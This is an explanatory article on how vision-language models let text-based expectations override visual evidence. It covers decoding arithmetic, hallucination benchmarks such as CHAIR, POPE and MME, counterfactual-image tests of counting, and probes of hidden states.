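# Language priors over visual evidence in vision-language models, and contrastive decoding as a remedy

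## What does it mean for a model to follow language instead of the image?

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives an image, encoded as a series of vectors, and writes text about it. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and read scanned documents. The text does not always match the image. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model receives a photograph of women playing soccer on a beach and has to fill the blank in the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The model may write "volleyball", the word that the caption alone makes likely.

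To decide whether language caused such an error, Fang and colleagues first run the model on the caption alone and keep the cases where it gives a wrong word. Then they add the image. If the same wrong word comes back, they count the case as biased by language. If the model switches to the right word, it has used the image. (Their study goes on to split the task into four stages, to find where the error arises.)

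### From image to text

Most open vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A projector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the user's text as one sequence.

The connection between an image encoder and a language model can be simple. In LLaVA, an open model from 2023, a single matrix of learned numbers joins the encoder CLIP to the language model Vicuna (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Its successor LLaVA-1.5, which appears in many later experiments, replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and takes images 336 pixels wide (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024). With patches 14 pixels wide, that makes 24 × 24 = 576 image vectors. CLIP remains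 one of the most popular encoders, along with SigLIP and InternViT, according to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). In the more recent Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors also enter the language model's context in the same way as the vectors of text tokens, which are words or pieces of words (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement as one formula:

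p(a | x, q) = f([Z; emb(q)]), with Z = P(E(x))

Here x is the image, q the question, a the answer, E the encoder, P the projector and f the language model. The square brackets mean that the image vectors Z and the word vectors emb(q) are joined end to end. In their system the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. They trained only the projector, so the language model kept the weights it had learned from text. Other developers also train the language model, and a few models have no separate encoder. But the language model is usually by far the largest part, and the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists this imbalance among the causes of text that contradicts the image.

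The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j)

Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with invented logits for the blank in the beach caption:

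| Token | Logit z | e^z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| volleyball | 2.0 | 7.39 | 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665 |
| soccer | 1.0 | 2.72 | 2.72 / 11.11 = 0.245 |
| frisbee | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 11.11 = 0.090 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, and a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is always e (about 2.7) times as probable.

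A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "volleyball". Direct sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so over many runs it gives "volleyball" about 67 times in 100, "soccer" 24 or 25 times and "frisbee" 9 times. Temperature, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Tokens* as a control on the sharpness of the distribution, allows settings between these two. The program divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "volleyball" rises to 0.87. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position.

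Now suppose that the logits in the table come from the caption alone, and that the photograph adds a fixed amount to the logit for "soccer". Real networks do not combine the two influences this simply. If the photograph adds 0.8, the probability of "soccer" rises to 0.42, but "volleyball" is still more likely at 0.51, so greedy decoding still writes it. The answer is wrong even though the image has changed the scores. If the photograph adds 1.5, "soccer" becomes the most likely word at 0.59. Greedy decoding is then right every time, while direct sampling is wrong in about 41 runs out of 100. The same model with the same logits can therefore get quite different test scores under the two decoding rules.

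### The language prior and its sources

The language prior is the preference for some words over others that a model has before the image is taken into account. In the example it is the first table. Fang and colleagues measure its strength by running the model without the image and comparing two probabilities, that of the word it prefers and that of the correct word:

prior score = p(preferred word) / (p(preferred word) + p(correct word))

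For the beach caption, this gives 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245) = 0.73. A value near 1 means the text alone makes the wrong word much more likely than the right one, so the image must provide strong evidence to reverse that preference.

One source of the prior is text pretraining, in which a language model learns to continue enormous amounts of text. Bai and colleagues give the example of a red banana, which a model may describe as yellow because so much text links bananas with that colour. Researchers have since tested models on many such counterfactual images.

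A second source is the image-caption data. Much of it comes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, some of which appear far more often than others. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked four models of the time to describe COCO images. Depending on the model, between 42% and 55% of the objects it wrongly named were among the ten most frequent in COCO. They also looked at co-occurrence, meaning how often objects appear together. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the wrongly named objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. These are correlations, and forks and tables also go together in ordinary text, so we can't tell from these counts how much of the habit came from the captions and how much from text pretraining.

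The third source is the words already written in the answer. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied the smaller captioning networks of their day and found that "sitting" and "top" often came just before a dining table that was not there. False objects also came late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption, but this is weak evidence on its own because captions tend to leave the setting to the end anyway. For a more direct comparison, they used a version of one network that could not name absent objects. Its captions matched the ordinary ones up to the first false object, and the words after it differed 47.3% of the time. One false object could lead to another, as when a false cat led to a false chair. Several studies in Bai and colleagues' survey report that in newer models, attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs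 the earlier parts of its input, shifts from the image to the text as the answer grows.

### Why training produces a prior, and why it usually helps

Vision-language models learn by next-token prediction. Developers give the model an image, a question and a correct answer, and adjust its parameters to lower the loss, which for each token is −log p(correct token). The loss depends only on that probability, not on whether the model derived it from the image or from the preceding words.

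Suppose the missing word in beach captions is "volleyball" nine times in ten and "soccer" the other time. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms). A model that has learned the nine-to-one ratio but ignores the image has a loss of 0.33, so using the image perfectly could remove at most another 0.33. The corrections to the model also shrink on average. For each example, the training signal on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, which is 0.1 for a volleyball caption and 0.9 for a soccer caption. The soccer captions push the model strongly towards using the image, but they are rare. Where context predicts the word badly, as with the colour of a stranger's coat, the image can still remove most of the loss, so training pushes the model much harder to use it.

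The way one captioning network's mistakes changed during training fits this account. Rohrbach and colleagues compared them with the mistakes of two other networks, one that predicted words only from earlier words and one that predicted objects only from the image. Early in training, the captioning network's mistakes resembled those of the text-only network, but later they came closer to those of the image-only one.

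The prior usually helps. It supplies grammar and fills in details that are blurred or hidden in the image. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, propose a way to weaken such priors but still call them "generally useful". Text also teaches a model about the visible world, which later makes images easier to interpret. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained sixteen language models of 3 billion parameters, each on text from a single kind of source, and then gave them all the same visual training. On tasks such as counting and judging spatial relations, the models that did best had learned from code, mathematics or academic writing, or from texts on art or food, which are full of visual description.

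Lee and colleagues' 743-billion-parameter model scored 42.3% without images and 56.8% with them on MMMU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions that come with images. Random guessing scores 12.2%, so the model achieved about two thirds of its lead over guessing from text alone. On a related test, the benefit of images varied by subject. They raised the model's accounting score from 36.7% to 56.7%, since the numbers were often only in the image, but brought no gain in art, where it scored 63.3% without them and 56.7% with them.

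### Object hallucination and its measurement

The most studied error is object hallucination, in which a model names an object that is not in the image. Bai and colleagues use the term more broadly to include wrong attributes (a white blossom described as pink) and wrong relations between objects that are present. The beach caption gets a relation wrong. Some men are playing volleyball in that photograph, so a check for absent objects would miss the error. Not every hallucinated object comes from the language prior, since a weak encoder can also mistake one thing for another.

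Rohrbach and colleagues separated the two causes with the same pair of comparison networks. One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image contained no fork. The image-only network predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only network predicted "fork" as the most likely last word.

Concern about language priors is older than today's vision-language models. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that a program could answer many of the questions in VQA, then the standard test of visual question answering, without seeing the image. Answering "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and answering "yes" was correct for 87% of those that began "Do you see a". "Yes" was so often right because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, and they rarely asked about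 an object, such as a clock tower, that wasn't there.

Goyal and colleagues addressed this by pairing images. For each question, workers chose one of 24 similar images with a different answer, so a system that relied on the question alone would get at least one of the pair wrong. The accuracy of the system that won the 2016 VQA challenge fell from 60.4% to 54.2% on the new data. After retraining on the full paired set, about twice as large as the old one, it reached 59.1%.

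#### CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues turned to captions in 2018 and introduced CHAIR, which has two versions:

- CHAIR-I = false object mentions / all object mentions
- CHAIR-S = captions with at least one false object / all captions

Lower scores are better on both CHAIR-I and CHAIR-S. For example, one photograph in the paper shows a woman with a phone and no bench. One network wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", and another wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone". The captions mention five objects in total, and one of them, the bench, is false, so CHAIR-I is 20%. One of the two captions contains an error, so CHAIR-S is 50%. To find the objects, a program matches words and their synonyms against COCO's 80 object categories. It counts an object as present if either the image labels or the human captions include it.

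CHAIR doesn't measure what a caption leaves out, so a model can improve its score by writing less. The score also depends on how the request is worded. LLaVA's CHAIR-S was 32.7% when Li and colleagues asked for "a short caption" and 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description", which produced longer captions.

#### POPE

Li and colleagues therefore proposed POPE, which replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". They took 500 COCO images and wrote six questions for each, three about objects in the picture and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects come from one of three lists, and each list makes its own version of the test:

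- random: any absent objects
- popular: the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset
- adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear together with the things in this picture

Later work, including that of Leng and colleagues, adds images from two further datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, for a total of 27,000 questions.

POPE has several scores. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects really present to which it answers "yes". F1 combines precision and recall (twice their product, divided by their sum). The yes-rate is simply how often the model answers "yes". Here are three imaginary models on 100 questions, 50 of which have the correct answer "yes":

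| Model | Correct "yes" | False "yes" | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 35 | 5 | 80% | 87.5% | 70% | 77.8% | 40% |
| Generous | 45 | 15 | 80% | 75% | 90% | 81.8% | 60% |
| Always "yes" | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

The cautious and generous models have the same accuracy, but the generous one, which answers "yes" more often, has an F1 four points higher. Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main score for POPE, so answering "yes" more often can look like progress even when accuracy doesn't change. A model that ignores the image and always answers "yes" still gets an F1 of 66.7%.

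This was a real problem in 2023, when LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions and another early model, MultiModal-GPT, did so for practically all of them. Bai and colleagues attributed this to training conversations that rarely include a question whose right answer is "no". This bias also weakens one argument for POPE. Li and colleagues reported that rewording the question hardly changed LLaVA's F1, which averaged 67.4% over four wordings, whereas CHAIR-I varied much more. But always answering "yes" would earn almost exactly the same F1 under any wording, so LLaVA's score had little room to change.

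InstructBLIP, the best model in their comparison, fell from 88.7% accuracy on the random questions to 81.4% on the popular and 74.4% on the adversarial ones. Its recall stayed at about 93% to 94% throughout, so nearly all of the lost accuracy came from questions about absent objects. The published recall and yes-rates imply that it wrongly answered "yes" for about 16% of the random absent objects, 31% of the popular ones and 45% of the adversarial ones, which usually appear alongside the objects in the picture.

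#### MME

A third benchmark, *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), appeared a month after POPE and covers 14 subtasks, from the existence, number, position and colour of objects to translation and simple arithmetic. Every image comes with two questions, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". Accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the stricter accuracy+ is the percentage of images for which both answers are correct. A subtask's score is the sum of the two percentages, with a maximum of 200, so the ten perception subtasks are worth up to 2,000 points and the four cognition subtasks up to 800.

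Suppose a model gets both questions right on 24 of 30 images, one right on four and none right on two. Its accuracy is 52 out of 60, or 86.7%, its accuracy+ is 80%, and its score is the sum of the two, 166.7. Random answers would average 75 points. Answering "yes" every time scores only 50, because it never gets both questions about an image right, so MME penalizes this more heavily than POPE does. The four subtasks on existence, number, position and colour, which later papers on hallucination often report separately, have 30 images each, so a single changed answer can move one of those scores by 5 points.

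## How do tests show that a model answers from its prior?

POPE, CHAIR and MME measure how often a model errs, but not why. Suppose a model reports a fork on a dining table, and the image's labels list no fork. The answer may have come from the language prior, but the encoder may also have mistaken a knife for a fork, or the annotators may have missed a fork. The error is evidence of reliance on the prior only if the prior predicts that particular answer and the image is clear enough to show the right one.

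It is also hard to tell from a correct answer about an ordinary photograph whether the model used the image. A model that says a dog has four legs may have counted them, or it may have recognized a dog and known the usual number. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) raises this problem for benchmarks made of collected photographs, where a model can often infer the answer from what usually appears together. It proposes using generated scenes instead, such as a small wooden boat inside a modern bathroom, in which the usual answer is wrong.

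### Questions asked without the image

A simple check is to ask the same question with and without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (June 2026), six open-weight models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image but only 5% to 9% without it, so those questions clearly required the image. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (October 2026), Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on a multiple-choice task about volume without any images, apparently because the task's fixed layout revealed the answers.

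Lucky guesses can inflate scores when models are tested without the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46% of 4,751 questions. If five models guess at random on a yes-or-no question, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%. The actual rate was 86% on yes-or-no questions and 61% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 70%, so guessing could account for both results. The 17.5% rate on the other open-ended questions is better evidence, because a lucky guess is much less likely there.

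A low score without the image doesn't mean that a model has no prior, since it may be confidently wrong. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, use those wrong answers to measure the prior. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 four-option questions about things that are rare but real, such as water that appears to flow upward in a magic performance. Like Fang and colleagues, they keep only the questions that a model gets wrong without the image, and then calculate how often it repeats its wrong answer with the image:

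prior adherence rate = wrong answers repeated with the image / wrong answers given without it

In October 2026, GPT-5.5 kept the answer it had given without the image on 26.0% of the questions. It switched to the right answer on 69.9% and to a different wrong answer on the remaining 4%. About 87% of its errors therefore repeated its answer from without the image, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Ma and colleagues elicit the prior from each model separately because priors differ between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer without the image less than 80% of the time.

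They also measure how far the image moves a model towards the right answer, even if it doesn't get there. For open models, whose probabilities are available, they calculate

information gain = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

where p₀ is the probability of the correct answer without the image and p₁ the probability with it. (A tiny constant in their version prevents division by zero.) If the probability rises from 1% to 40%, the gain is 4.2, although another answer may still be more likely. The smallest model they tested, with half a billion parameters, had an average gain of 2.8, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of the correct answer by about 17. It was still right on only 21% of the questions. The image had an effect, but usually not enough to overcome the prior.

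A test can also change the prior and leave the image alone. Fang and colleagues reworded a caption without changing its meaning. The caption was about a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her face. After the rewording, the text-only probability of the wrong word "nose" fell from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer with the image changed from "nose" to "face". This is one of ten cases they selected as illustrations, so it demonstrates the effect but not how common it is.

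### Images that contradict common knowledge

Withholding the image doesn't reveal every prior. "How many legs does this animal have?" has no obvious answer until the model recognizes the animal. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, therefore kept the question neutral and altered the image to contradict the prior. They added a fifth leg to a puma, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and an extra row to a chessboard. Their benchmark, VLMBias, covers seven subjects: animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. It has 464 distinct images, each in three sizes.

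Vo and colleagues tested five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In a preliminary check, all five identified and counted correctly on every unaltered image. For each altered image, they then asked two counting questions and one yes-or-no question, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?". On the yes-or-no questions, average accuracy over all subjects fell from 100% for the originals to 25.1% for the altered images. But the right answer was always "yes" for an original and "no" for an altered image, so a model that tended to answer "yes" would show the same fall.

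The counting questions avoid that problem. On the altered images, the models gave the right number only 17.1% of the time, and 75.7% of their answers would have been correct for the familiar version. For animals, 2.1% of the answers were right and 94.1% gave the usual number of legs. The overall averages include the optical illusions, which have only two possible answers and on which the models scored 51%, about chance. For the other six subjects, the averages are 11.4% right and 80.1% matching the familiar version.

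Vo and colleagues next removed the background, which can help a model recognize the subject. Counting accuracy rose by 21.1 points to 38.1%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. The background therefore contributes to the error. But the share of answers that were neither correct nor expected rose from about 7% to 27%, which means that many answers that no longer followed the prior were miscounts.

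Text can also make the error worse. When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above the picture, accuracy fell from 17.1% to 12.6%, even though the part the model had to count was unchanged.

Not all the expected answers came from prior knowledge, because a pattern within the image can lead to the same kind of mistake as a language prior. The patterned grids are new drawings in which the number of dots or tally marks follows a regular pattern except in one cell. No training text could have taught the models what belongs in that cell, yet 43.5% of their answers matched the number that fit the pattern.

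### CounterCount

Some of these tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to the prior. For instance, an altered Go board has 18 or 20 lines in one direction, and a model may miscount them. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) mostly uses small numbers instead. The study appeared in May 2026, and the results below come from a revised version that includes models released as late as July.

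The dataset has 554 pairs of images. In each pair, one image shows something familiar and the other shows the same thing with the wrong number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. An image generator made the ordinary picture and then changed only that part, and people checked every pair. Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions because models tend to answer "yes". In their main test, the model chooses from four numbers: the true count, the usual count and two others. For a parrot with four legs, the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5.

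One study tested 14 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, plus GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures come from majority votes among 25 people who had passed a qualifying test, so a single person would probably do somewhat worse.

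The models chose the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the usual count, as a language prior would predict. When they had to write the number without answer options, they were right 46.8% of the time and gave the usual count 39.3% of the time. The usual count still made up 74% of their errors, so the options didn't create the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the open-weight Gemma 4 31B.

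Counting ability still affected accuracy, which fell on altered images from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. The models gave the usual count more often when a part had been removed (64% to 67% of images) than when one had been added (22% to 36%).

#### What triggers the usual count

Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific names in the question with general ones, such as "parrot" with "animal", and the results barely changed. They conclude that the model recalls the usual count after recognizing the subject in the image. If so, making the subject harder to recognize should reduce the error. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, average accuracy rose by 4.3 points. The gain may be small partly because a sharp leg or feather can still identify the animal. But when Vo and colleagues named the subject in the question, two models lost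 4.8 points on average, mostly on chess pieces.

#### Evidence that the model has but does not use

Alzahrani and colleagues also measured the attention inside the models from the position that produces the answer to the image vectors covering the altered part. This attention was 35% higher in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% higher in Gemma 3 4B when the answer was right than when it was wrong. This correlation doesn't show that more attention caused the right answers, since some images may be easier and also attract more attention to the right place.

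They therefore increased the models' attention to the relevant part of the image. A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads. In 5% to 10% of the heads, they multiplied the weight on the relevant image vectors by two or three before the model rescaled the weights to add up to one. In some versions, they also blocked these heads' attention to the rest of the image. All 14 open-weight models improved, by 3.3 points on average. The intervention added no information to the image vectors, so the vectors must already have contained the evidence for at least some of the answers the models had got wrong.

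That gain supports only a limited conclusion, because about half the answers were wrong to begin with and the intervention corrected only a small fraction of them. It also relied on human annotations of where the altered part was, and Alzahrani and colleagues reported the best of 12 settings for each model. The experiment shows that the activations contain some of the missing evidence, but it doesn't establish at which layer the usual count overrides the visual evidence, or that the remaining errors have the same cause.

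### False objects that usually belong to the scene

In object hallucination, the expected answer is often an object that usually appears with the others in the picture. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, measure this with a simple ratio:

C(a, o) = N(a, o) / N(a)

Here N(a) is the number of COCO images that contain object a, and N(a, o) is the number that contain both a and o. Suppose 1,000 images contain a dining table and 400 of them also contain a fork. Then C(table, fork) is 400/1,000 = 0.4. If 500 images contain a fork, C(fork, table) is 400/500 = 0.8, so a fork is a stronger sign of a table than a table is of a fork.

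Most pictures contain several objects, so the scores for each pair have to be combined. If C(person, fork) is 0.03 and C(table, fork) is 0.4, a picture of a person at a table has an average score of 0.215 for "fork" and a maximum of 0.4. Chen and colleagues use these scores to choose false options for questions about 2,000 COCO images. One option has the highest maximum, another the highest average, another the lowest average, and another is chosen at random. A model that follows co-occurrence would tend to prefer an absent fork to an absent surfboard, while poor vision alone is unlikely to cause this preference unless something in the picture looks like a fork.

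The POPE results from 2023 fit this prediction. InstructBLIP gave more false "yes" answers on the adversarial questions than on the popular ones. The popular questions already ask about the most frequent absent objects, so frequency alone can't explain the difference. Leng and colleagues later tested whether image noise makes such errors more common.

Missing labels could account for some of that rise. A fork that annotators overlook is much more likely to be on a dining table than on a beach, and if a model detects it, its correct "yes" is counted as false. Editing the image removes this doubt, because the researcher knows that the object is gone. Vo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models often still reported common objects that researchers had erased from their usual scenes.

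*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced expected objects in images with unexpected ones, such as a microscope in a laboratory with a toaster. It asked models whether each object was visible before and after the change, and counted a case as correct only if all four answers were right. In July 2026 the best of six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 10% of cases right. The average was 4.2%, below the 6.25% that coin flips would give. These numbers don't show how often such errors occur in practice, because the test included only cases that Gemini 3.5 Flash had got wrong. But the five models that weren't used to select the cases also did badly.

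### Are altered images a fair test?

Altered images may look unnatural, or the change may be hard to see. Image generators also often fail to draw what the researcher wants. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 images generated for counting passed human review. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. If such an image entered a test unchecked, a model that correctly counted four rings would be marked wrong. Human review is therefore essential, and both VLMBias and CounterCount used it.

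The human scores, both on CounterCount and in a study by Vo and colleagues, are strong evidence that the changes are visible. Vo and colleagues showed pictures of animals to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. People who saw the altered animals for 0.2 seconds counted the legs correctly half the time, and 34% of their answers were the usual number. So people also fall back on what they expect when they can barely look, but with 2 seconds they were right 94% of the time. This study covered only animals, so it doesn't show that the altered flags and game boards are equally easy.

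Results from other models also suggest that the extra legs are visible. Moondream, a 2-billion-parameter model that counts by listing the location of each item, scored 74% on the same animals. Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the encoder output of a small LLaVA model that distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy. The full model scored 50% and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged mammals. The classifier's score may be somewhat inflated, because the classifier could have learned to detect traces of the editing that added the leg.

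Generated images may also contain flaws that confuse a model in other ways. To check this, Lan and colleagues edited 20 real photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash counted correctly in 6 of them (30%) and in 26 of 100 generated images (26%). Twenty photographs are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that generated images are much harder. For ViSiP-Bench, Ma and colleagues instead used photographs of unusual but real things where they could find them.

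Reasonable caution does not seem to be the main reason models miscount in altered images. A model might be right to distrust an apparent fifth leg on a dog, since in everyday photographs it probably belongs to another dog. If that caution caused most of the errors, a warning should remove most of them. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy on altered images rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%, while people stayed at about 98%. A similar instruction from Vo and colleagues added 1.9 points.

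### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table lists results for larger commercial models, including a score from *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026). In that paper's benchmark, PriVE-Bench, the model is given the original image next to the altered one. Having both images raised GPT-5's counting accuracy by 11.6 points, but the model still got most of the questions wrong.

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Task | Correct |
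|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias | 2025 | GPT-5 | Counting | 30.7% |
| VLMBias | July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Counting and yes-or-no questions | 60.3% |
| PriVE-Bench | July 2026 | GPT-5 | Counting, with the original alongside | 26.7% |
| SABRE-Prior | July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Four tasks, preselected for difficulty | 31.3% |
| SABRE-Prior | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Four tasks, preselected for difficulty | 18.0% |
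| CounterCount | About September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Counting, four options | 47.5% |
| ViSiP-Bench | October 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Rare scenes, four options | 69.9% |
| ViSiP-Bench | October 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Rare scenes, four options | 68.0% |
| ViSiP-Bench | October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rare scenes, four options | 65.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.3% on one benchmark and 65.9% on another, so scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. The two VLMBias scores are more comparable, although the mix of questions may differ, and they suggest considerable progress within a year. Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored above 80% on three older benchmarks in which the image conflicts with common knowledge. Stronger models have come out since these tests and may make fewer such errors.

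## Does the model fail to see, or see and then override what it saw?

A model shown a picture of a blue banana may say the banana is yellow. It may have failed to see the colour because the encoder or the projector lost it, so the language model had only its prior to go on. Or the colour may have reached the language model, but the prior outweighed it.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the encoder or projector lost the colour, a classifier should find no trace of "blue" in the vectors inside the language model, and no change to the language model should bring out the right answer. If the prior outweighed the colour, a classifier should find "blue" even when the model answers "yellow", and weakening the prior should correct some of the answers. Contrastive decoding could help only in the second case, because subtracting the prior can't supply information that never reached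 the language model.

The visual evidence may also have some effect but be too weak to outweigh the language prior. In the beach example, the photograph added only 0.8 to the logit for "soccer", which was not enough to change the answer. Either clearer visual evidence or a weaker prior would have corrected it. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Prompts Override Vision* that the relative importance of limited vision and dominant language is still unclear, and they built a benchmark, HalluScope, to separate the two. Other recent experiments mostly find that the visual evidence does reach the language model, although the evidence from some is weaker than it appears.

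### Simpler questions about the same picture

Fang and colleagues look for the source of the error by asking the model simpler questions about the picture. They divide the caption task into four stages, ending with filling the blank. The table shows their questions for the beach photograph and the average accuracy of four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the biased cases, the model made an error from the text alone and kept it when given the image, while in the unbiased cases it corrected the error.

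| Stage | Questions | Right answer | Biased cases | Unbiased cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the evidence | Is soccer being played in the image? | Yes | 81.8% | 91.6% |
| 2. Connect it with the right people | Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball? | Yes | 83.6% | 94.3% |
| 3. Reject the misleading cue | Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer? | No | 24.1% | 57.8% |

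The two groups differ by 9.8, 10.7 and 33.7 points. Even in the biased cases, the models usually identified the right activity and matched it to the right people, but their main difficulty was rejecting the false alternative.

A tendency to answer "yes" may explain some of the low scores in the third stage, the only one where "no" is correct. It doesn't easily explain why the biased cases scored so much lower than the unbiased ones. But the third stage is very similar to the caption task. We would expect a model that fills the blank with "volleyball" to agree that the women are playing volleyball, so the large gap is better evidence that the error is consistent than of what causes it.

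The clearest evidence of an override would be a model that answers all of these questions correctly and still gets the caption wrong. Fang and colleagues found such cases in five models. In each, caption accuracy was lower, by 1.8 to 7.8 points, when the text-only prior score was 0.99 or higher. Some of the groups were small, however. The largest drop, from 97.7% to 89.9%, is based on 43 cases with a weaker prior and 99 with a stronger one.

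Overrides of this kind were uncommon. Models that passed the first three stages completed 90% to 98% of the captions correctly, even though the caption alone often strongly favoured a wrong word.

A regression on all 2,839 captions likewise linked a higher prior score with lower accuracy in all five models. It also included cross-modal coverage, Fang and colleagues' term for the share of relevant visual facts that the caption already states. For one picture of a woman holding a baby, the caption mentioned four of the five relevant facts that annotators listed, so its coverage was 0.8. Higher coverage went with higher accuracy in four of the five models, so the text around the blank can help a model use the image as well as mislead it.

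All of this evidence is correlational. To change the prior directly, Fang and colleagues reworded captions while keeping their meaning, as in the mushroom example. They collected 100 pairs of captions for each model. One caption described two men jumping, one in an orange shirt, and left out the colour of the other man's shirt. Rewording it lowered the prior score for "blue" from above 0.9999 to 0.88, and the answer with the image changed from "blue" to the correct "yellow". The score depends on the difference between the two words' logits, which fell from more than 9 to 2, so the image had to shift the logits much less to change the answer.

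Fang and colleagues kept only rewordings that weakened the prior and left the answers to the first three stages correct, so the pairs can't show how often such reversals happen. A new wording may also affect how the model reads the image, so the prior may not be the only cause.

The four stages are diagnostic questions, not steps that anyone has observed inside the network. Each question requires a separate run, so a correct answer to "Are the women playing soccer?" shows that the model can extract this fact when asked, but it may not have done so while filling in the blank.

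### Visual information in the hidden states

To study the process itself, researchers look inside the language model, which has a few dozen layers. The model keeps a vector, called the hidden state, for each position in the sequence, and each layer updates that vector in two steps. An attention module adds information from other positions, and then a feed-forward module adds the result of a calculation on that position alone. After the last layer, the model computes the logits for the next token from the hidden state at the last position.

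Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, ran ten models on six benchmarks with and without the images. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the last position's hidden states with and without the image. This distance is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. They averaged it separately for questions where removing the image changed the model's answer and questions where it did not.

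In the early layers, the two averages were about the same. From a certain layer on, the distance was clearly larger for the questions whose answers had changed. Long and colleagues call this layer the visual integration point. It was around layers 18 to 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and about 60% of the way through Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

This suggests that the image begins to influence the answer fairly late, but part of the pattern follows from how Long and colleagues sorted the questions. If two runs give different answers, the hidden states producing them must differ too, so the two groups had to separate before the output. They also chose the layer by hand for each model in the main analysis.

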